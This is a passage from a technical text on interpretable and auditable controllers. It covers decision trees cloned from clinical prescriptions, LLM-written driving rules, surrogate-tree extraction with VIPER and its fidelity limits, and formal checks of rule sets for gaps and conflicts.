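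Treatment policies can't be learned by trial and error on patients, so Matsson, Litman and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, trained decision trees on records of what doctors had prescribed. One of their two datasets covers 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and eight classes of treatment. A single tree described the prescriptions poorly because most patients stay on the drug they already take. The top of the tree split mainly on the previous treatment, and the same rules were repeated under each drug. They therefore used three trees, one for the first treatment, one for whether to switch and one for what to switch to. The trees place each patient in a group of similar patients, and the policy recommends the treatment that doctors most often chose for that group.

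No doctor has treated patients with this policy. Matsson and colleagues estimated its value from past records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched it. For arthritis, the estimated disease activity was 1.8 points lower per treatment stage than under actual practice, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate activity. After weighting, the estimate is based on the equivalent of about 406 patients.

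For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the same method gave the tree policy 74.1 against 71.6 for actual practice, on a scale from −100 if every patient dies to +100 if every patient survives. The tree policy's estimate rested on the equivalent of 64 patients, out of 2,297 in the test set. Estimates for four reinforcement learning policies rested on the equivalent of fewer than 20 patients each. A policy that chose treatments at random got the highest estimate, 97.9, from the equivalent of 1.6 patients. The tree policy is at least close enough to what doctors do that the records provide some evidence about it. Even so, the estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

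### Rules that a language model writes

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, had a language model write a decision tree for motorway driving. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, plays three roles:

1. The planner receives a description of the road, the driving rules and a target style, such as conservative or aggressive. It writes tactics in English, each with a name, a condition for use, a priority and a procedure.
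2. The coder turns the tactics into a Python function that takes the traffic situation and returns one of five actions: speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or carry on.
3. The function drives in a simulator. After a crash, the summariser receives the vehicles' recent movements along with the tactics and the code. It decides whether the tactics or the code were at fault and sends advice for the next attempt.

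The finished function drives without the language model and takes less than a millionth of a second per decision. DiLu, an earlier system that calls the language model each time, took 12 to 14 seconds per decision in the same tests, which is too slow for a simulated car that needs a decision every second.

The Python code drives the car, so an auditor should read it rather than rely on the English tactics. The two can disagree, which is why the summariser has to look for faults in the code separately. The tactics and the summariser's advice are still worth keeping because they may record why a condition is there. The group that specified TCAS II had no such record for its pseudocode.

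Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with DiLu and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. These are the average times before a run ended, over 20 random scenarios per setting:

| Traffic density | Lanes | ADRD | DiLu | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| 2.5 | 5 | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| 3.0 | 6 | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

The times are hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not give the time limit for a run. A run ends at that preset limit, or earlier if something hazardous happens, such as a crash. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used a limit of 30 seconds in its tests, while the simulator's default is 40 seconds, according to Farama's *Highway* documentation.

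Either limit implies many crashes. In the lightest traffic, ADRD's 20 runs lasted 503 seconds in total, so at most 16 of them can have reached a 30-second limit, and at most 12 a 40-second limit. In the densest traffic, at least 11 runs ended early under the shorter limit and at least 14 under the longer one, so the rules failed more than half the time even though ADRD had the best average in every setting.

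Its lead over DiLu is also small. In the lightest traffic it totals 43 seconds over all 20 runs, a difference that two early crashes could explain, and in the middle setting it is only 15 seconds.

The lead over PPO is large, but PPO's 10.90 seconds looks like a weak baseline, as it had only 90,000 steps of training. Wen and colleagues tested another reinforcement-learning method after 600,000 training episodes, with the same number of lanes and density. It survived 30 seconds in 69% of runs, so it must have averaged at least 20.7 seconds. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, such as the speeds they allow.

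The task is easier than real driving in that the simulator gives the function exact positions and speeds, so it never has to recognise anything. But the car also cannot stop, because its lowest speed is 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and this makes the task harder. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable under any rules.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues measured how the trees grew with traffic under the aggressive style:

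| Traffic density | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 34 |

All three densities are lower than any in the driving tests, so the table does not give the size of the trees that produced the driving times. The last tree has only four more nodes than the one before it but is almost three times as deep. More than half of its nodes must lie on a single path, so it is close to one long list of exceptions. To know when the last rule on that path applies, a reader has to keep track of more than 30 earlier tests.

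Language models can produce shorter controllers for simpler tasks. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to land a simulated spacecraft, kept the better ones and had the model vary them. The resulting 59-line program landed the spacecraft in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for PPO, but its average reward was lower than that of neural networks. An auditor would probably care more about landings than average reward, but someone has to choose the measure before the search begins, because the search keeps the programs that score best.

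### Whether readable rules cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models they can read whenever the stakes are high. She objects to the usual alternative, which is to keep the black box and add an explanation of it. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so the added explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

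Matsson and colleagues mention an earlier sepsis policy, learned through reinforcement learning, that recommended lower doses of blood-pressure drugs than doctors gave severely ill patients. Because the policy was a neural network, it was difficult to find out why. A decision tree would at least have shown which measurements led to that dose.

The usual objection to using the rules as the controller is that a simple model has to leave out some of the world's complexity. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes a dispute between those who expect accuracy to fall as models get simpler and those who accept this in theory but say the loss seldom appears in practice.

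Recent measurements support both sides. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the readable model misranked 17 more pairs in every 1,000. The paper describes this as a real loss in performance and finds that a black box with explanations performs well on its data. Rudin's objection still holds, because the explanations match the black box only on average and may not match it in a particular case.

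In the clinical study, the three-tree model predicted what doctors would prescribe for arthritis better than a recurrent neural network that read the patient's full history, scoring 94.9 against 91.8 on the same measure (out of 100). For sepsis the network did better, with 88.1 against 86.9 for the best tree. Matsson and colleagues had noticed that arthritis treatment is mostly a question of whether to switch, and they built the trees around that. Sepsis doctors adjust fluids and drugs continuously, so the same idea did not help there. Readable models seem to do well when somebody finds the right structure for them, which takes time. Training can take longer too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that training takes significantly longer for methods that explicitly keep the model small.

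nuPlan is a driving simulator built from recorded drives, in which the planner's actions affect what happens next. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the highest-scoring planner in this kind of test at nuPlan's 2023 competition was mostly rule-based. Its rules came from PDM-Closed.

The benchmark may have helped it, however. The other cars in nuPlan follow the same car-following formula that PDM-Closed uses to generate its candidates. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with cars under a learned model that behaves more like human traffic. They then ran the planners again on randomly chosen scenes and on hard ones:

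| Driver | Random scenes, original traffic | Random scenes, realistic traffic | Hard scenes, original traffic | Hard scenes, realistic traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recorded human driving | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

With the original traffic, PDM-Closed scored higher than the human drivers recorded in the benchmark, which was reason for suspicion. With realistic traffic, it still narrowly beat the learned planner on random scenes but clearly lost on hard ones.

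Learned planners do not always do better in hard scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners on road works reconstructed from dashcam videos. When the other traffic did not react to the car, the rule-based PDM-Closed beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points, although it drove very conservatively. The type of planner that performs best has also kept changing. In 2026, *RAD-LAD* reported a new rule-based planner that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids of it, while *Mosaic* named a learned planner as the best open-source system on nuPlan.

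On this evidence, developers should test a readable planner before assuming it will drive worse. Hybrids often score best, but they give up part of what makes rules auditable. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* proposes a hybrid in which PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its candidates score zero, and then a neural network takes over. The readable part covers routine driving, while the network handles situations where no candidate is acceptable under the rules, which are likely the ones that worry an auditor most.

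### When a predicate is wrong

The nuPlan planners all receive the true positions of other road users from the simulator. A real car must estimate them from camera images and other sensor data, usually with a neural network, and errors in these estimates are the most common reason the car's behaviour departs from a written rule.

Suppose the rule for school buses is perfect, but the camera software misses one stopped bus in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters, the car will fail to stop for ten buses while following its rule exactly. Now suppose the software also misses flashing lights one time in 100 and an extended stop arm one time in 100, and that detecting either signal is enough to make the car stop. If the two kinds of miss are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 encounters, which raises the total from ten failures to about 11. If they always happen together, perhaps because low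 sun hides both signals, the total is about 110. The rule is the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only by testing the camera software.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested hand-written rules on the imperfect perception of UniAD, a neural network that takes in camera images, detects and predicts the surrounding traffic, and plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced its planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones, which combined four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing how to drive along it. In a photorealistic simulator, nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, against 32.0 for UniAD.

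UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Some of those crashes may come from perception and others from planning, and telling them apart requires running the planners on the true positions as well.

The hand-written planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 of 80 for UniAD's planner, but it did no better against cars that steered towards it. UniAD did not forecast that those cars would turn, and a rule that checks the planned path against a wrong forecast will approve a path that leads to a crash.

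Engineers can write rules that tolerate some errors. In Turkcan's system, the detector finds only about 75% of people and the same share of bicycles and motorcycles in a set of test photographs. If those rates held for each frame independently, the system would detect both members of a pair in only 56% of frames. The 58-frame memory for cyclists is meant to bridge such gaps. In simulations that included missed detections, adding a second camera without changing the rule raised the share of dangerous moments caught by 10 to 13 percentage points.

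The predicates also depend on numbers that are not among the five parameters. The software counts something as a cyclist if the detector's confidence is at least 0.1. It treats two detections within three metres as the same object, and it keeps predicting the position of a lost object for up to ten seconds. All three numbers affect when the bell rings, so they belong in the specification too.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. NTSB investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, so she was more than 100 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop under hard braking. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian.

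An auditor could have learned from the rules what would follow from a misclassification, though not that this one would occur. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so even the right classification might not have helped. When the system detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do to avoid braking for false alarms. An auditor could have questioned all three design decisions in advance. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at her phone.

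Perception errors can also affect some people more than others. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the amount absorbed, using a curve that its makers fitted to measurements on volunteers. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken from the same patients at almost the same time. In one hospital's data, when the oximeter showed a seemingly acceptable 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The study grouped patients by race and did not measure skin colour, but dark pigment absorbs some of the light and is the likely cause.

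At those rates, a ventilator with the rule "if oxygen saturation is below 92%, give more oxygen" would leave dangerously low oxygen levels untreated in 117 of every 1,000 readings in this range from Black patients, and 36 of every 1,000 from white patients. Reading the rule would not reveal this difference, because the rule does not mention race or skin. A test on all patients together could also miss it. If 90% of the readings came from white patients and 10% from Black patients, the overall error rate would be 4.4%, close to the 3.6% rate for white patients alone.

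## Extracting a decision tree from a neural network and measuring the match

Engineers often have a neural network that works well but no written rules that describe it. They can train a surrogate tree to copy this source network. An auditor who reads the tree needs to know where it differs from the network if the network stays in use. If the tree replaces the network, those differences matter less than how well the tree controls the system.

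### How VIPER extracts a tree

The obvious method, training a tree on recordings of the network's behavior, tends to fail because a good network's recordings contain few examples of things going wrong, such as a car drifting out of its lane. After one small steering error, the tree is in a situation that its training data do not cover, and its next error is likely to be larger.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that lets the tree make its mistakes during training. It has five steps:

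1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record every situation it reaches. In the first round the current policy is the source network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. For each situation, look up the action that the source network would take, and add the pair to a growing dataset.
3. Give each situation a weight according to how much a wrong action could cost there, and draw a training set in which situations with large weights appear more often.
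4. Train a new tree on that set.
5. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Running the student and labelling its situations with the expert's actions is an older idea, from an algorithm called DAgger. VIPER adds the weights. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. The minimum runs over all actions, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action first.

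Suppose V is 100 everywhere. On an empty road, the worst action might lower the total to 98, which gives a weight of 2. Behind a stopped school bus, the worst action might lower it to 0, which gives a weight of 100. If one situation in 1,000 involves a stopped bus, these weights raise the share of such situations in the training set from 0.1% to almost 5%.

Some networks give each action a probability and do not estimate future reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. With two actions, a situation gets a weight of 3.9 if the network gives one action a probability of 98%, and 0.2 if the higher probability is 55%. These weights measure the network's confidence, which is only a rough guide to how much a choice matters, since a network can give one action a high probability even when the choice hardly affects future reward.

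Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. After 80 rounds of ten games, it produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score of 21. Without the weights, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 7,967 nodes. A score of 20 took fewer nodes, 127 with the weights and 3,459 without them.

Later tests support the design, at least on games and simulated robots. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies, many of them trees, to expert networks. Training a small policy only on recordings of the expert worked less well than training it on situations it had reached itself, and VIPER's kind of weighting did best on Atari video games. The small policies almost always matched the experts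 on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on Atari games and simulated robots.

*DiPRL* (2026) presents another way to learn readable policies, with VIPER as a baseline, and reports the same pattern. VIPER's tree matched the network at balancing a pole on a cart. On a puzzle where the player must fetch a key and open a door, the tree scored 0.55 and the network scored 0.97. At landing a simulated spacecraft, where 200 points usually counts as success, the tree scored 164 and the network scored 283.

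### When agreement favours the worse policy

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which choosing a policy by plain agreement with the network leads to the wrong choice. With numbers filled in, the example is a corridor of squares numbered from −10 to 10, with a robot starting at square 0. A door in square −9 leads to a prize of 33 points, square 10 holds a prize of 32.5, and square −10 is a dead end. The source network moves the robot toward the door from anywhere between the two ends, so the robot walks left and collects 33 points.

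Suppose the only policies simple enough to write down are "always go left" and "always go right". Each makes 11 decisions before its run ends.

| Policy | Decisions that match the network | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 11 | 32.5 |

The rule "always go left" matches the network's actions until the agent reaches the door, but then the agent walks past it. The rule "always go right" differs from the network at nearly every step and loses half a point.

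Adding up the loss from each action ranks the two policies correctly. Going right from square 0 loses nothing, because the robot could still turn round and reach the door in time. Going right from square 9 loses 0.5, because the robot gives up the door for the smaller prize. Going left from square −9 loses 33. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up along a policy's own run, always equal the difference between the network's reward and the policy's. The totals here are 33 for "always go left" and 0.5 for "always go right".

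VIPER only approximates this loss, because it has to set the weights before the new tree exists. It uses the worst possible action in place of the tree's action. In the corridor, trying to leave through a door that isn't there ends the run with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 33 in every square from −9 to 9, so the weights do not single out the square with the door. The weights help when only a few situations allow a disastrous mistake, as in the school bus example.

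### What fidelity leaves out

The formula for a surrogate tree's fidelity is:

fidelity = situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action / situations tested

A tree can have high fidelity without testing anything about the situation. If a network chooses "drive normally" in 95% of situations, a tree that always answers "drive normally" has a fidelity of 95%. The score also depends on where the situations come from. A tree can match the network well on situations from the network's own runs but badly on situations that the tree's errors lead to.

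Copies with higher fidelity do not always perform better. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) made simple copies of networks that play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to score each action, agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but played slightly better than the network.

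The predicates in Qian and Zhao's trees are hard to interpret. The networks worked from pictures of the screen, which the researchers compressed into 16 numbers with no stated meaning. One path in a Ms. Pac-Man tree starts by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. An auditor can follow that path exactly but cannot compare it with a requirement such as "move away from a ghost".

When a network's output is a number, exact matches are rare, so researchers use R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the copy reproduces. As with exact matches, a high score doesn't guarantee that the copy has kept what makes the network useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several copies that tracked their networks closely but predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model trained directly on it.

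In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote readable copies of 32 clinical models that it could examine only by sending them inputs. The copies' average R² was 0.976. Neural networks were the hardest to copy, with an average error of 0.269 in the log-odds (the logarithm of the predicted odds). An error of that size turns a predicted risk of 10% into 12.7% or 7.8%. If a hospital treats patients whose risk is above 12%, a copy with that error can disagree with the network about whom to treat.

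A copy can also choose the same actions as the network for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models and finds that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input. This matters to an auditor who reads a path in a surrogate tree as the reason for the network's action, because fidelity measures only whether the tree and the network choose the same action.

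### Extracting trees from a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used extracted trees to estimate how often simulated drones would collide. In their main experiment, five drones have 200 steps to reach three stationary targets on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one square, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight squares. The networks learned what to send during training, so nobody wrote down what the messages mean.

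Farooq and Iqbal trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 pairs of situations and actions, taken from 1,000 episodes. They measured fidelity on another 20,000 pairs. A tree that used only a drone's 14 raw observations, such as its position and speed, agreed with the network 78.2% of the time. Those observations leave out the messages, which the network does receive. They also force the tree to build up ideas such as distance from many separate tests, because each test compares a single number with a threshold. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 further inputs by hand and added them in groups:

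| Inputs to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Raw observations only | 78.2% |
| Plus spatial inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
| Plus communication inputs, such as the messages received | 94.7% |
| Plus task inputs, such as the time remaining | 97.9% |

The extra inputs will become predicates, and someone has to check the code that computes them. A few come from inside the network. The network gives each incoming message an attention weight that determines how much the message counts. The trees use a lookup table that matches those weights 96.2% of the time. Fewer than 3% of the trees' tests depend on the table, so its errors have little effect here.

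Each tree reaches an action after at most 15 tests, but it contains about 1,800 tests in total, one at each internal node. Raising the limit to 20 increased the number of nodes to about 4,200 but fidelity to only 98.3%. Trees this large are common enough that *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) presents a way to prune extracted trees step by step, keeping a cut only if a statistical test shows that the policy still performs about as well.

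Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a given model. The model differs from the trees in two ways. At each leaf, it usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, because the network doesn't always take the same action in cases that reach the same leaf. It also represents only two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistical approximations, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 recorded runs.

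The collision probability, summed over all ten pairs, was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. With the random actions switched off, it was 0.25%. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed one on reaching every target in time and one on dividing up the work.

To find out whether the networks behave the same way, Farooq and Iqbal ran them in 10,000 simulated episodes:

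| Property | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team reaches at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team reaches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The drones make a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did a little better in every row, so the trees gave slightly conservative estimates. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the safety results transfer from the trees to the networks, but only the first three rows are about safety. The comparison leaves out the other two safety requirements, avoiding deadlock and keeping the whole team in contact. Those were measured only for the tree model, at 0.8% for deadlock and 94.3% for staying in contact.

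### From the tree's risk to the network's

Farooq and Iqbal also state a bound that would make the simulation unnecessary if it were tight enough:

p_network ≤ p_tree + H·ε

Each of the two probabilities is the chance that something bad happens during an episode. H is the number of steps, and ε is the share of situations in which the tree and the network disagree, which equals one minus the fidelity.

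The network's collision risk can exceed the tree's by at most H·ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the average probability that the two disagree at a given step. If both start in the same situation and face the same chance events, they stay in identical situations as long as they choose the same actions, so either both collide or neither does. Their outcomes can differ only if they disagree at least once, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is H·ε. This bound holds only if ε is measured in situations typical of the network's runs.

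With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. The added term is the average number of disagreements in a full-length episode, and the bound allows for each one to end in a crash.

For a single controller, ε would have to be at most 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005 to keep the added risk to 1%, or a fidelity of 99.995%. Here five drones each choose an action at every step, and a disagreement between the tree and the network on any drone's action can change what happens next. If ε is the disagreement rate for one drone, the added term is five times larger and the required fidelity is 99.999%.

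Even showing that a tree was this good would be hard. If a tree matched the network in all of 20,000 independent tests, an auditor could be 95% confident only that the mismatch rate ε was below 0.00015, which allows up to 3% added risk over 200 steps. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 60,000 tests without a mismatch, and more in practice, because situations from the same episode resemble one another.

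The bound is loose because most disagreements are harmless. If the tree moves a drone up when the network would have moved it left, the difference has little effect in an empty part of the grid but may cause a crash next to another drone. Farooq and Iqbal therefore looked at where the disagreements occurred. About 68% were in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within message range, and only 7% were within two squares of another drone. They say this is why the tree and network figures are close for safety and further apart for teamwork.

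That is a sensible explanation, but whether 7% is low depends on how much time the drones spend that close together. If it is 2% of the time, the tree is wrong there 3.5 times as often as on average. Also, 7% of 4.2 is still about 0.3 disagreements per drone in each episode. Even if only those could lead to a collision, the bound would allow an added risk of about 30 percentage points for each drone.

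The evidence that drones controlled by the networks seldom collide therefore comes from running the networks for 10,000 episodes, which an auditor could have done without extracting any trees. The trees can still suggest what to test. Farooq and Iqbal propose tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that a person can read. If such a piece showed a drone ignoring a neighbour on its left when a target is close, an auditor could set up that situation and watch what the network does.

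### Copies that control differently

A decision tree copied from a network can succeed at the same task and still be a different kind of controller. In the student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree to copy a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network can push the cart with any force between −3 and 3. To collect examples of recovery, they added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the pole sometimes came close to falling. They also gave the tree an extra input that combines the pole's angle with how fast the angle is changing, because a pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs less of a push.

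The tree applies at most seven yes-or-no tests, so it can produce at most 128 different forces. It kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the network had, and its forces closely matched the network's when both received the same situations. But when the tree was in control, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network had pushed smoothly. The pole rocked between two angles instead of standing nearly still. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could badly wear real machinery.

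This showed up when they plotted the force over time, but not in the success rate or the fidelity. They reported rocking of about 0.5 radians to either side, which cannot be right because an episode ends in failure at 0.21 radians. The force plot is better evidence than that number.

An extracted tree can also do better than its network. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to operate a small simulated power grid. It relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected inside the substations. The extracted tree had 199 nodes and chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. In 99.9% of them, its action was among the network's top three. They then ran each controller through 100 episodes of up to three weeks:

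| Controller | Agreement with the network | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 |
| Source network | – | 37 |
| Extracted tree | 78.3% | 59 |
| Extracted forest of 100 trees | 63.3% | 59 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for the tree's improvement over the network. The tree learned only from moments when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so it did not use nodes on situations that needed no action. The network also had not finished learning and still chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the randomness. Testing the network with its preferred action every time would measure how much.

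The network responded mainly to how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree responded mainly to how the substations were connected, so an operator who read the tree to learn what the network reacts to would be misled. The tree could also make poor choices if familiar connections occurred with unfamiliar loads. In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 20% above its limit.

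In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) report a similar result for driving. They used safety distances to train a network to drive safely, then extracted a tree from it with a method designed to keep the tree safe. The tree was safer than the network.

A surrogate can make a model look better than it is. The tree extracted from the grid network lasts three weeks in 59 episodes out of 100, but the network itself lasts that long in 37.

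### Deploying the tree or keeping the network

When a tree controls a system as well as its network does, engineers have a good reason to deploy the tree instead. The network is then only a training tool, and an auditor no longer has to check how closely the tree matches it. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend this view of extraction, though they would also limit the tree's actions and add a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations.

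A deployed tree is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. They then ran an automatic search for failures and found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that case, and proved with a second search that no failures remained. Engineers cannot insert such a rule into a network's weights, although they can put a shield around the network.

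The network in this episode did not have that fault, so the extraction must have introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Engineers who deploy a tree should therefore test it as a new controller and not rely on the network's record. The tests should cover good behavior that the network showed even though nobody had specified it, such as pushing the cart smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing their tree's output with a filter. The filter would be part of the controller, so an auditor would have to check that it does not delay an urgent push.

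Sometimes the tree is worse than the network, as it was on the key puzzle and the spacecraft landing. The developers may then prefer to keep the network and test it directly, using the tree only for ideas about where the network might fail.

Engineers can also copy the network into a controller instead of a tree. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) does this for driving, using controllers that plan a short way ahead under explicit constraints. These controllers failed less often than the networks they were copied from, mostly because they left the road less often. The improvement was clearest for a small network that made many mistakes. For a large network that already drove well, the main benefit was that engineers could verify the constraints. Such a controller is harder to read than a small tree, but an auditor can compare each constraint with a requirement.

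It is harder to decide whether to replace the drones' networks with the trees. By the estimates, doing so would raise the collision rate from 0.2% to 0.3% and lower the share of episodes in which the team reaches all three targets from 48.2% to 43.8%, but an auditor could then examine the program that flies the drones. However, the trees' most common test uses the distance to the nearest target, and a drone senses targets only within two squares. Before deploying the trees, someone would have to establish that a drone in flight can evaluate the trees' tests.

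## Proving that a tree or a network is safe

A proof covers every situation in a stated range, not only those that somebody tested. This makes it very strong evidence, though it is always about a mathematical description of the system. The simplest proofs concern the rules alone and need no description of the world around them.

### Gaps and conflicts in a rule set

Suppose an insulin pump follows these three rules, with invented thresholds in mg/dL:

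```
1. glucose below 80       -> suspend insulin
2. glucose above 180      -> give an extra dose
3. glucose falling fast   -> suspend insulin
```

Each rule looks sensible. Together they give this:

| Glucose | Falling fast | Not falling fast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Suspend (rules 1 and 3) | Suspend (rule 1) |
| 80 to 180 | Suspend (rule 3) | No rule applies |
| Above 180 | Extra dose (rule 2) and suspend (rule 3) | Extra dose (rule 2) |

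The rules leave a gap when glucose is normal and steady, which is probably the most common situation. Whoever wrote them no doubt meant the pump to carry on as before but didn't say so. Rules 2 and 3 conflict when glucose is high but falling fast. Rules 1 and 3 also overlap, but this does no harm because they agree. Adding a fourth rule, "otherwise keep the usual rate", closes the gap, and giving rule 3 priority over rule 2 resolves the conflict.

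Nobody can fill in such a table for a large rule set, since 30 yes-or-no predicates give more than a billion situations. Engineers use a solver instead, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To look for gaps, they give it a formula that is true when no rule applies:

```
not (glucose < 80) and not (glucose > 180) and not falling_fast
```

A steady reading of 120 matches none of the rules, so the solver reports a gap. To find conflicts, the solver checks each pair of rules with different actions for a situation in which both conditions hold. It also needs constraints that relate the predicates. If it treats "below 80" and "above 180" as independent, it will report a conflict between rules 1 and 2 that can never happen. Checking for conflicts can find errors like the one in TCAS II, where the same conditions led to two different sensitivity levels.

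A decision tree automatically passes the checks for gaps and conflicts, because every test has two branches and every path ends in one action. A forgotten situation still reaches some leaf, where the action may be wrong, so the check for gaps doesn't catch it. The school bus tree passes both checks but still lets the car leave too early.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, ran both checks on ACAS Xu, a real collision-avoidance system for drones. The system picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory determines which of five lookup tables it uses to find the next one, and each table covers nearly 90 million situations.

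Boniol and colleagues turned each table into a binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree with its identical branches merged. They wrote one formula per advisory, true in exactly the situations where the table selects that advisory, and checked that exactly one formula was true in every situation. The check was almost certain to pass because the table lists one best advisory per situation, so it mainly confirms that the translation introduced no overlaps or gaps. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, compared with 944 megabytes for a table. Written as a computer program, they are about 1.5 million lines long, which is too much for a person to read, but a computer can still check them exactly.

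### Following a tree through its environment

Rules without gaps or conflicts can still cause a crash. To prove that they won't, engineers need a model of the environment, which gives the next state for each state and action.

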